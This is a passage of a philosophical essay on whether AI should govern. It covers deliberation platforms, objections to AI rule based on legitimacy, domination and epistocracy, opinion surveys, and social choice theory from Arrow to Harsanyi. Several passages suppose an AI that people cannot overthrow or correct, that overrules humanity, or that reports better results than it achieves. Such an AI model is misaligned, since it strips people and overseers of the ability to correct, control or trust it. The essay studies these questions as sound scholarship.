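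Public bodies have begun to try such tools anyway. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has piloted a platform, DELiberationIO, with the city government of Washington, DC, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that AI makes structured dialogue possible among tens of thousands of people, but that democratic institutions can't yet govern it properly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) adds that some groups may be much less willing than others to accept an AI mediator. If those groups stay away, the aims will reflect the views of those comfortable with the technology.

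Understanding the choices is harder than finding the time. To revise an aim sensibly, people need to know what they would give up under each alternative, and under this arrangement they learn that from the AI. Suppose San Diego's 200 remaining people had refused shared dormitories but would have accepted private rooms at a modest extra cost. If the AI left this option out of its report, it would lead the council to settle for 90% without overruling anyone. The council could not detect the omission from the magical decision box's good record, because the record covers only the results of the plans that were chosen. People who want to revise their aims therefore need more insight into the box than Sætra asks for.

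Second opinions would help, and Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants everyone to have access to them. In *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), he uses that term for AI tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see the facts, understand trade-offs and contest power. In his three-layer plan, AI should inform people and governments better, act as a faithful delegate for each citizen, and operate under rules that stop the companies behind it from dominating everyone else. A delegate could watch council meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner and suggest how to vote. Hall does not expect any of this to resolve conflicts of values.

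His own research shows how far such delegates have to go:

- In Japan, AI models steered left-wing voters towards the Communist Party, apparently because they could read its website but little from newspapers or other parties.
- An AI that recommended how to vote on shareholder proposals often matched professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed its advice.
- Agents that did repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists, whatever their owners believed.
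- A group of agents that he asked to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing else.

Hall considers these to be design problems that researchers can solve, and better sources and training would probably fix the first two. He is more worried about ownership, because the companies that run the models can change a delegate's behaviour at any time. A citizen who wants to complain about one of those companies may also be relying on its product to do so. Hall hopes companies will accept outside checks, but admits they have weak incentives to give up power.

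*Habermolt* goes further by proposing that AI representatives deliberate in people's place. This would save the most time, but a representative that agrees to new aims in each round is choosing them for its owner, at least until the owner reads the result and objects. It may also lack the knowledge that makes revision worthwhile. Kidney patients could say what was wrong with the old formula because they had waited under it. An AI representative would know that only if the patient had explained it, which takes some of the time the representative was supposed to save.

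## The objection that even a correct AI ruler would lack the right to rule

Even if an AI found the best policies, by whatever standard, many political philosophers would deny that it had legitimacy, meaning a government's right to rule as distinct from the quality of its decisions. A doctor may know better than a patient whether the patient needs an operation, but still needs the patient's consent to operate. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

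The comparison with medicine is limited, because a patient who refuses an operation mostly harms himself, while a taxpayer who refuses to pay harms everyone else. Any government therefore has to compel people sometimes. Philosophers disagree about what gives it the right to do so, and they have at least three separate reasons for thinking an AI would lack that right.

### Reasons that citizens cannot follow

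Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people participate in and understand those decisions. A tax office could drift into algocracy without any machine seizing power, by letting software suggest whom to audit and later letting it send the summonses too.

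Danaher's small-scale example is Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each incoming item to any shelf with free space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. He thinks knowing the general purpose is not enough when the state uses force. A citizen whom the tax software singles out should be able to examine and dispute the factors behind the choice, though not necessarily every detail of the program.

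He considers four ways of keeping people involved, and doubts that any would be enough by itself:

- **Human review.** Nobody can usefully review a system that nobody understands. If experts can understand it, citizens and courts have to rely on those experts, and rule by software becomes rule by specialists.
- **Drugs or implants that improve people's thinking.** These might bring more people up to the level of the cleverest, but the cleverest cannot follow a calculation over billions of data points either.
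- **Recording devices with which citizens watch the authorities.** They would collect evidence of what officials did without explaining what the software did.
- **A personal AI for every citizen.** Somebody else would have to build it. In chess, the most successful teams of people and computers were those in which the person deferred to the computer, so a personal AI might make its owner more passive.

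Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both the procedure and its results. A large enough improvement in policy could therefore outweigh a loss of understanding, so he does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms. Software can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make it less biased than officials.

### A kind master

An AI could explain its decisions perfectly and still have everyone at its mercy. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, bases his objection on the work of Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave with a kind owner is therefore unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the owner allows it.

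Elected governments constantly interfere in people's lives. According to Sparrow, this is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge what the government does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. If a superintelligent AI could defeat every attempt to overthrow it, people would depend on its goodwill, as pets depend on their owners', even if it was friendly and did not want to harm them. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

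Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give everyone a reason to hope there is no God, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in people's lives and nobody could prevent it. He also describes two futures in which a decadent humanity decides to attack any alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligent AI. In one, humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, and the slaughter goes ahead. In the other, the AI can overrule people and stops them. The second future is better, even though its AI dominates humanity. Luck infers that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody stopping them for the right reasons. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right one to do this.

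His example shows that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom from domination, but it supports a power to stop exterminations, which is much narrower than a power to set taxes and run schools. He also compares the AI to parents, who dominate their children for good reasons, but parents lose most of that authority when their children grow up.

Because this objection concerns power, it does not apply to an AI adviser that ministers can ignore, but it may apply to the people behind an AI. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed, though it does not command anyone to slow down. If this is coercion, the main coercer is whoever chose the limit. Similarly, an AI ruler that stayed under its makers' control would give a company or a ministry power over everyone else.

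### Doing right together

Epistocracy is rule by those most likely to make correct decisions. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, thinks the most popular objections to it do not apply to AI. One familiar objection, which Sætra describes in his defence of AI technocracy, is that giving graduates extra votes would favour the social groups most of them come from. An AI belongs to no social group, although its training could still favour one.

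Donahue's own objection is that any form of epistocracy gives a people too little chance to build a collective record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose two countries close their brutal prisons. In the first, citizens campaign for twenty years, lose several votes and gradually change their neighbours' minds. In the second, an AI closes the prisons on its first day in office. People in the second country can still be kind to former prisoners as individuals, but they have not reformed their country together.

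This objection would hold even if the AI explained every decision and people could switch it off. But the prisoners in the first country endure up to twenty more years of brutality for the sake of their fellow citizens' achievement, and they would surely choose the AI. Bentham's Bulldog, who wants to hand most decisions to morally reflective AIs, could make the same point about every serious wrong that people are slow to correct. Donahue's argument seems more persuasive against a permanent transfer of power, after which a people would never again decide anything important, than against letting an AI end one urgent injustice. The argument also allows that a people could achieve something by choosing good aims if an AI only finds the means.

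### Six conditions for a superhuman authority

Rost asks whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately hold even limited power. The AI in this thought experiment has a fixed task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and leaves everything else to existing governments. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. It must then meet six conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to make the arrangement inadequate:

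| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The AI's authority has a justification that citizens can assess | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Somebody can demand explanations and impose penalties | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
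| Non-domination | People can contest and direct its power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if the AI breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost counts the failures on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, meaning they follow from the arrangement itself and would persist however engineers built the AI. Subsidiarity fails because legislatures that saw the AI doing well would vote to give it more tasks, and a crisis might push it beyond its mandate. Each step could be democratic, yet local governments would end up with little to do.

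Existing institutions survive some of these weaknesses because their checks work separately. A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that with a superintelligent AI the checks would fail together, because they all depend on overseers who can judge the AI's work. Cincinnatus became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rome could trust him partly because other Romans could have punished him for staying on.

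Rost took the conditions from democratic and republican theory, so an undemocratic ruler was always likely to do badly. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the accountability condition. This shows that the conditions can be met one at a time. But Rost admits that existing unelected bodies do not fully satisfy all six, so the AI's failures don't by themselves show that it would be worse than what it replaced. Mulligan, a philosopher writing in *Social Theory and Practice*, makes a similar complaint about Estlund's requirement that governments justify themselves with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. He argues that the objections to epistocracy based on this requirement would also rule out democracy.

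The finding on legitimacy also depends on the AI's reasoning being beyond human understanding. Rost expects this, because an AI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose its advantage. But finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A head teacher may be unable to devise a timetable for 1,000 pupils, but can quickly confirm that a computer's timetable has no clashes. An AI might likewise discover a policy in a way nobody could repeat, then defend it with evidence people could examine. Checking would help less here than with timetables, because people agree on what a clash is but disagree about what a good policy is.

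### Sætra's five replies

Sætra anticipated some of these criticisms in 2020, when he considered five political objections to AI technocracy:

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need political activity to flourish, as Aristotle thought | Few people are politically active now, and debates about basic values could involve more of them |
| People will not accept a government in which they take no part | Everyone could take an equal part in choosing society's values, and few people shape policy today |
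| Machines cannot be moral, so they should not make decisions that affect wellbeing | This would rule out even brake assistance in cars, and what matters is who answers for the machine |
| Nobody can fully understand or control an AI's decisions | People can judge the AI by its results, as politicians already judge experts |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for what an AI decides | The law could hold its makers responsible, or a human council could oversee it |

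Sætra's fourth reply, to Danaher, is that an AI technocracy need only be better than present arrangements, not ideal. He argues that people gain if policies improve and the rest of political life gets no worse. Danaher had already answered that today's deference to experts is a flaw people should correct if they can. A minister who distrusts one economist can also ask another to explain the first one's reasoning, but nobody could explain the reasoning of Sætra's magical decision box. Sætra's reply therefore meets Danaher's objection only where the system that AI replaces is equally impenetrable.

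The first two replies partly answer Donahue's objection, because a people that argued its way to better values would have achieved something together. They do not answer the objection from domination, and Sætra explicitly leaves the loss of freedom outside his article. His requirement that people be able to supervise the AI and scale it back would answer the domination objection if they really could do so. This is a more reasonable hope for the near-future systems he was writing about than for Sparrow's superintelligence.

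His answer on responsibility is the least satisfactory. If a company pays damages for a bad housing policy, the money may compensate the tenants, but it does not let them change the policy. A council overseeing the AI could change it, if the council understood enough to know when to intervene.

### Whether good results are enough

An instrumentalist about government would reject all these demands for something beyond results. On this view, a government has the right to rule because it governs well, and elections are valuable only for the good government they produce. Arandjelović, in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, accordingly favours using AI to replace democracy with something better. If an AI's policies are the best available, as this discussion has granted, the instrumentalist has no objection to its rule.

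Danaher replies by describing a court that finds the truth more often by treating witnesses cruelly. Most people would think its procedure illegitimate however accurate its verdicts were. But he acknowledges that an instrumentalist can count the witnesses' suffering among the results, so the example does not settle the matter.

Rost calls instrumentalism the strongest case for AI government but raises a more serious difficulty. To know that an AI governs well, people need measures of success. They also need to know whether those measures capture what they care about, and a superintelligent AI might be the only one able to tell them. This problem remains even if the AI's policies are the best, because a policy can be the best without anyone being able to know it. The instrumentalist can insist that the AI would then have the right to rule, but citizens would still have no good way to distinguish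 it from an AI that governed worse but reported better results.

The difficulty is smaller for some tasks. People don't need superhuman intelligence to notice that power cuts have stopped or that fewer infants are dying. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already had good reason to do, and people could judge an AI that ran the electricity grid by that standard. Rost suggests confining any such AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Instrumentalism thus supports giving an AI particular jobs more clearly than it supports letting one maximise everybody's welfare.

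Voters could also keep the power to dismiss the AI. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, a 2025 paper, argues that they probably would not use it, because nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent. This may overstate how deferential voters are. People regularly vote out governments they think are competent, because they dislike them or want a change.

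### What people say they would accept

Sætra's second objection is a prediction about what people will accept, so surveys can help test it. Acceptance does not give a government the right to rule, since people have accepted tyrants, but a government that most people rejected would have to rely heavily on force.

Survey results on AI in government depend a great deal on the question. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports a January 2019 poll by researchers at IE University in Spain, in which a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. The university later asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with algorithms. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that most Europeans supported the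 idea, although 69% of Britons opposed it, and that 75% of people in China were in favour and 60% in the United States were against. Because replacing some members is a milder proposal than replacing politicians as policymakers, the two surveys do not show that support doubled.

Many young Americans supported a bolder proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of policy decisions. *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* reports a 2025 survey of likely voters aged 18 to 39 only, run by Rasmussen Reports with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. It found 41% in favour (21% strongly), 49% opposed and 10% unsure. It also found that 36% would let an AI determine people's rights, including those to speech, religion and property.

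The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asks people around the world whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their political representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% agreed in 2025. The ninth round of the survey, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, found almost the same share, 36.6%. Someone could agree and still want to vote, because the question is about how well AI would decide, not whether it should be the one to decide.

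The project also reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) instead describes the finding as 58% trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusting elected officials to do so. These two totals do not show how many individuals trust the chatbot more.

Few surveys ask people to assume that the AI is better, but a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) did so for medical scans. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human, 81% of Americans would want both to read their scan, 14% only a human, and 3% only the AI. These answers concern medicine rather than government, but they suggest that proof of superior accuracy would not persuade most people to do without human judgement. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*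 describes another American survey, in which only 26% would let AI even assist with parole decisions. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan are open to legislators using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions over to it.

### An AI minister and the promise of human control

Albania's government appointed the chatbot Diella in September 2025, and Project Liberty called it the world's first AI minister. In November 2026 the Constitutional Court let the appointment stand, partly because the government had created no new ministry. The ruling does not settle whether a machine could lawfully exercise a minister's powers, so Diella's rank is weak evidence that a state has accepted rule by AI.

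Other governments are preparing for AI systems that act on their behalf with little supervision. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 article by officials from several countries, describes systems in which a person sets the goal and boundaries but doesn't direct each step. The officials think such systems could be valuable, but say the systems' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe.

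Leading AI developers and at least one head of government have said that people should stay in control of AI, but they differ on how long and under whose authority. In its revised Model Spec of October 2026, OpenAI says it wants its models to serve what people value, within firm boundaries it sets and subject to human oversight. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, while people cannot yet verify how far they can trust an AI's values and judgement. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

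Anthropic's reason would no longer apply if people could verify that an AI was wise and well-intentioned, but Burnham's "always" would still apply even if everyone knew the ruler was right. Neither position settles which humans should be in control. If a company sets the limits on how an AI governs, citizens escape domination only if they can contest the company's decisions as well as the AI's.

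## Whether the welfare of many people can be put on one scale

An AI can find the best policy for a society only if one policy is better than the rest. People who say that an AI should maximise human welfare assume that one is, and so do many who say it has no right to rule. Since the 1950s, economists have asked whether the preferences or welfare of many people can be combined into a single ranking of policies. Some have proved that this is impossible, but each proof depends on assumptions that a planner may be able to drop.

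### A vote that goes round in a circle

Three council members have to decide how to spend a budget, and they rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Homes | Treatment | Grants |
| Member 2 | Treatment | Grants | Homes |
| Member 3 | Grants | Homes | Treatment |

Two members out of three prefer homes to treatment, two prefer treatment to grants, and two prefer grants to homes. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result. If the council first votes on homes against treatment, homes win and then lose to grants. If it starts with treatment against grants, treatment wins and then loses to homes.

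The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method of combining people's rankings would do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he wanted a method to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
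- If everybody prefers one option to another, the society ranks it higher too.
- No one person's preferences prevail in every case.
- The society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The council's rankings help to show why. A group is decisive if the society must adopt any preference that all its members share. The third condition makes the whole population decisive. Suppose any decisive group is split in two, and the first half has Member 1's ranking, the second half has Member 2's, and everyone outside the group has Member 3's. Both halves prefer treatment to grants, so the society must rank treatment above grants.

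If the society also ranks homes above grants, the first half has prevailed against everybody else, because nobody else prefers homes to grants. If it does not, grants are at least level with homes. Treatment beats grants, so it also beats homes, and the second half has prevailed against everybody else. Either way, a smaller group has got what it wanted on one pair of options, and the other conditions imply that it can decide every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person who decides every pair, which the fourth condition forbids.

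Real preferences are sometimes more orderly than this. If the members disagreed only about how much to spend, and each liked an amount less the further it was from their own favourite, majority voting would produce a consistent ranking with the middle member's favourite at the top. Discussion sometimes moves people towards this pattern. But homes, treatment and grants cannot be ordered from less to more, and a planner for a whole society would face many choices like that.

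A more promising way out is to give the method more information. Arrow's methods use only each person's ranking of the options, so a mild preference for grants counts as much as a desperate need for a home. Arrow accepted this because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense".

### What comparisons between people make possible

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result no longer holds if a planner can compare one person's welfare with another's. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out how the kind of comparison limits the rules that a planner can use. The results below assume versions of Arrow's conditions and, in the last two rows, that the rule treats people alike:

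| What the planner knows | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| How each person ranks the options | None |
| How large each person's gains are compared with that person's other gains | None |
| Who is better off than whom | Judge each policy by the person at one position, such as the worst-off or the middle one |
| Whose gain or loss is larger | Add up everybody's welfare |

In the third row, a modest requirement not to favour the better-off leaves only the rule of helping the worst-off person. The choice between helping the worst-off and raising the total therefore depends partly on what a planner can measure. An AI that could tell who was suffering most, but not how much a given benefit would help each person, could follow the rule of helping the worst-off but not the rule of raising the total.

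A planner that can make both kinds of comparison has more freedom, but its rule still cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Suppose the rule treats welfare levels of 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 8 and 14. Roberts shows that it must then also treat 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18, because these cases differ only in the unit of measurement. Most of the power means allowed by Berdoz and Wattenhofer also need a zero that stands for the same quality of life for everyone. For example, the geometric mean ranks 8 and 14 above 10 and 10, but subtracting 7 from every number reverses this ranking.

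Economists have long disagreed about whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Lionel Robbins called such comparisons meaningless in 1935. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and uses the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice might serve as a common unit. A planner could add up welfare in these units only if the smallest noticeable increase were worth the same to everyone, which measuring what people notice could not establish.

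Sen's own example is easier to accept, since few people doubt that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Comparisons of welfare may therefore be possible in some cases and not in others. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models them as an incomplete ranking.

Rough comparisons can still settle some decisions. Suppose an AI can establish only that one unit on Ann's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Bob's. If a policy gives Ann 10 units and Bob loses 4, total welfare rises at any rate in that range, because Ann's gain is worth at least 5 of Bob's units. If Bob loses 8, total welfare could rise or fall, and the AI cannot determine which. Most budget disputes are probably closer to this second case than to Nero's fire.

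### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that anyone who accepts three reasonable principles about risky prospects must rank those prospects for a society by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. First, each person ranks prospects in line with expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a number, its utility, then multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Second, the society's ranking follows the same theory. Third, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

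Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* for two people sharing out fruit, and the same steps work for housing. Ann and Bob are both sleeping on the street, and the best outcome for each is a flat. Ann could also have a room in a shared house. She finds the room exactly as good as a 60% chance of the flat and a 40% chance of staying on the street, so on a scale where the street is 0 and the flat is 1, the room has a utility of 0.6. Bob values a treatment place at 0.4 in the same way.

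Now compare two coin tosses:

- In the first, heads gives Ann her room and Bob his treatment place, and tails leaves both on the street.
- In the second, heads gives Ann her room and leaves Bob on the street, and tails gives Bob his place and leaves Ann there.

In either toss, each of them has an even chance of being helped. Neither toss is better for either person, so by the third condition the two tosses are equally good overall. If leaving both on the street counts as zero, half the value of helping both equals half the value of helping Ann alone plus half the value of helping Bob alone, so the value of helping both is the sum of the other two. Giving Ann her room has 0.6 of the value of giving her the flat, since she is the only person affected. For the same reason, giving Bob his room has 0.4 of the value of giving him the flat.

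The theorem does not determine how much weight Ann's flat should get compared with Bob's. The first coin toss helps both people or neither, whereas the second always helps only one. An egalitarian who cares about equality of outcomes may prefer the first, even though it is no better for Ann or for Bob, and would therefore reject Harsanyi's third condition.

Sen made a different objection, that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of welfare. Ann's 0.6 describes which gambles she would accept, and a cautious person may reject gambles for reasons unrelated to how good each outcome would be. Suppose living on the street has a welfare of 0, living in a shared room 36 and living in a flat 100. Suppose also that Ann and Bob are both cautious enough for their utilities to be the square roots of these figures, which are 0, 6 and 10. The city can give Ann a flat and leave Bob on the street, or give each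 of them a shared room. Total welfare is higher with the flat, by 100 to 72, but total utility is higher with the shared rooms, by 12 to 10. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen's verdict that the theorem gives "only linearity".

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" probably did not refer to any one numerical scale. If so, Harsanyi's scale was a reasonable way to make them precise, and the dispute is largely about words.

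Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent scale of welfare. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who adds up welfare on that scale and also meets Harsanyi's conditions when outcomes are risky. They prove that the independent scale must then match the utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. A utilitarian who values Ann's room at 36 and the flat at 100 cannot meet the conditions, because he values a 60% chance of the flat at 60, while Ann considers that chance exactly as good as the room. He has to give up either his scale or his respect for her attitude to risk.

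Harsanyi's theorem therefore shows that an AI has to add people's utilities if it follows expected utility theory and never overrides a unanimous preference between risky prospects, but it does not prove that the AI should maximise total welfare. A designer who wants to combine the same utilities differently should be able to say which of these principles the AI will break.

### Values without a common measure

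All this assumes that each person's own welfare can be measured on a single scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Spizzirri concludes in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that if Berlin was right, no utility function can fully represent human values, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes.

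A standard argument for incommensurability, which the philosopher Joseph Raz used, starts from a small improvement. Suppose one plan leaves homeless people free to refuse shelter, and another forces them indoors and prevents ten deaths a year. After careful thought, a councillor judges that neither plan is better. The city then finds a way to save $50,000 a year on the first plan without changing anything else. This makes the first plan slightly better than before, but she still thinks that neither plan is better than the other. If the original plans had been equally good, the improved one would now be better than the second. So in her judgement the original plans were not equal, although neither was better. No pair of scores can represent this judgement, because any two numbers are equal or one is larger.

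The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that such options are still comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Sceptics reply that the councillor may simply not know which plan is better. Someone who lifts two heavy suitcases may be unable to tell which weighs more, even after a coin is slipped into one, yet each has a definite weight. Berlin's followers would say that liberty and lives have no such weight to discover. The small-improvement argument cannot settle this, because the councillor would make the same judgements whether she was ignorant or right. A wiser AI might know which plan is better if she is ignorant, but greater intelligence would not provide an answer if she is right.

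Governments do choose between such plans, and every choice implies a trade-off, but choosing a plan does not show that it was better, just as choosing one of two careers does not show that the other would have been worse. A planner that leaves some options unranked could end up spending $50,000 more a year for no benefit. It could switch from the cheaper version of the first plan to the second plan, since the second is no worse, and later switch to the original first plan, since that is no worse than the second. The planner can avoid this by remembering which options it has turned down and never accepting one that is worse than any of them, so it can plan coherently without a single scale.

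A designer might instead give freedom its own score and add it to the score for welfare. This requires a measure of welfare whose unit is not arbitrary. If plan X yields 10 more units of welfare than plan Y, and Y earns 15 more points for freedom, Y wins by 5. If the designer then halves the size of the welfare unit, X's lead in welfare becomes 20 units and X wins by 5. Roberts proves that if a planner can compare only levels and differences of welfare, considerations such as freedom can affect its ranking only by changing how much weight each person's welfare gets.

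### Populations of different sizes

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed group of people, but policies on families, migration and the climate also affect how many people will exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no AI system making important decisions about human lives should have an objective function in the strict sense. He relies on proofs by Arrhenius, who was also a critic of the idea of wicked problems. The simplest shows that four plausible principles contradict each other. In the following example, a welfare of 100 is an excellent life and anything from 1 to 3 is barely worth living:

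1. Start with a million people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add 999 million people at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the change does not make things worse.
2. Replace this very unequal population with one of the same size in which everybody has 2. Total welfare rises from 1.1 billion to 2 billion and inequality disappears, so this is not worse either.
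3. Raise everybody from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the million people at 100. Most people feel that some small and flourishing population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that a billion people with welfare 3 are better than a million with welfare 100, which contradicts the fourth. Every complete ranking has to reject at least one step. Adding up welfare means rejecting the fourth, and averaging it means rejecting the first, because the new people lower the average from 100 to 1.1.

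Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build either answer into an AI while people disagree so much. He would let the AI treat some comparisons as uncertain, and he proves that it must be uncertain about at least two of them. In the example, if the AI doubted only the fourth step, the first three would still imply that the larger population was better, which would remove the doubt. The AI must therefore doubt at least one earlier step as well.

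The four steps create no difficulty for a city dividing a budget among its present residents. They matter more when a policy changes who will be born, though even then an AI can usually avoid comparing a million people with a billion. Eckersley replies that small decisions can violate such principles too. Arrhenius's proof rules out a complete ranking of all possible populations that respects every one of these principles, but it does not rule out ranking the options a government actually faces.

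### Policies that change what people want

Some policies change the preferences by which people will judge them. Suppose a city must choose between a motorway and a railway. People who grow up with the motorway will come to like large gardens and driving, and people who grow up with the railway will come to like busy streets. Their satisfaction might look like this:

| | Satisfaction with the motorway | Satisfaction with the railway |
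|---|---|---|
| Judged by the tastes the motorway creates | 8 | 5 |
| Judged by the tastes the railway creates | 4 | 7 |

Whichever option the city builds, its residents will later say the city chose well. In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) use the term "process limit" for this kind of feedback, in which optimising changes the standard that defines the best option. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model excludes this feedback by keeping preferences fixed.

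A planner could go by the tastes people have now, but a government that had always done so would have had little reason to teach children to enjoy books their parents did not read. The planner could instead compare the 8 with the 7 and build the motorway, on the grounds that what matters is how satisfied people are. An AI that followed this rule would look for the easiest way to satisfy people, which might be to persuade them to want less. The planner could also choose a policy only if it is better by both sets of tastes, but neither option here is.

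Korinek and Balwit (2022) warn in *Aligned with Whom?* that an AI operator who cared equally about everyone and acted on society's preferences would become a dictator as soon as those preferences changed, unless a democratic process could correct the operator. This is a good reason to update the objective when preferences change. But if the AI has influenced the change, updating makes the problem above worse, because the AI can then help to set its own objective.

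Defining welfare as a list of goods such as health and friendship would give the planner a standard that does not change with people's tastes. A railway that left people healthier would count as better for them whether or not they came to like it. But somebody would have to write the list, and people whose tastes it ignored could reasonably complain that the AI was maximising somebody else's idea of what is good for them.

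### Choosing from the frontier

Computer scientists have a standard way to handle several aims at once. They score each option separately on every aim and discard any option that another one beats on one count without doing worse on the rest. Whatever remains is the Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on one count without a loss on another. Here are six ways to spend the same homelessness budget:

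| Plan | People in stable homes | People sober | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 200 | Yes |
| B | 700 | 400 | Yes |
| C | 600 | 350 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 500 | 500 | Yes |
| E | 400 | 450 | No, D is better on both |
| F | 300 | 150 | No, all the others are better on both |

The planner can rule out half of the plans before anyone has said how much sobriety matters. Spizzirri objects that it must still pick one of the remaining three, and he thinks it can do so in only three ways. It can use hidden weights, which brings back the common scale. It can choose arbitrarily, but then its choice no longer reflects human values. Or it can ask people each time, which would take too long. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, agree that the frontier leaves the main question unanswered, because deciding what is fair means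 choosing a point on it.

Spizzirri is right that picking a plan works much like setting a weight. An AI that chooses B acts as if one sober person counts for between one and two people in stable homes, since A would score higher than B if the weight were below that range, and D would if it were above. But people can set such weights openly, and they don't need to do so for every decision. A council could vote on a range once a year. If its members disagreed about the exact weight but all thought that a sober person should count for less than two people in stable homes, they could rule out D and choose between A and B.

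Spizzirri also objects that facts about what people choose cannot show what is right. This would be a strong objection to the claim that the council had discovered the true value of sobriety. But the council is making a decision, and an AI can carry out a decision without believing that it is the only correct one. Spizzirri mainly objects to a fixed objective that stops responding to the people it governs, and a yearly vote would avoid that.

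Korinek and Balwit give the best answer available to someone who wants an AI to maximise welfare. They accept that a society has no complete ranking of its options, but point out that people agree about many of the most important comparisons, for example that it is good to save lives. They define an AI as aligned with society if it never contradicts the partial ranking formed by these agreements. Rights similarly rule out some actions and leave people free to disagree about the rest.

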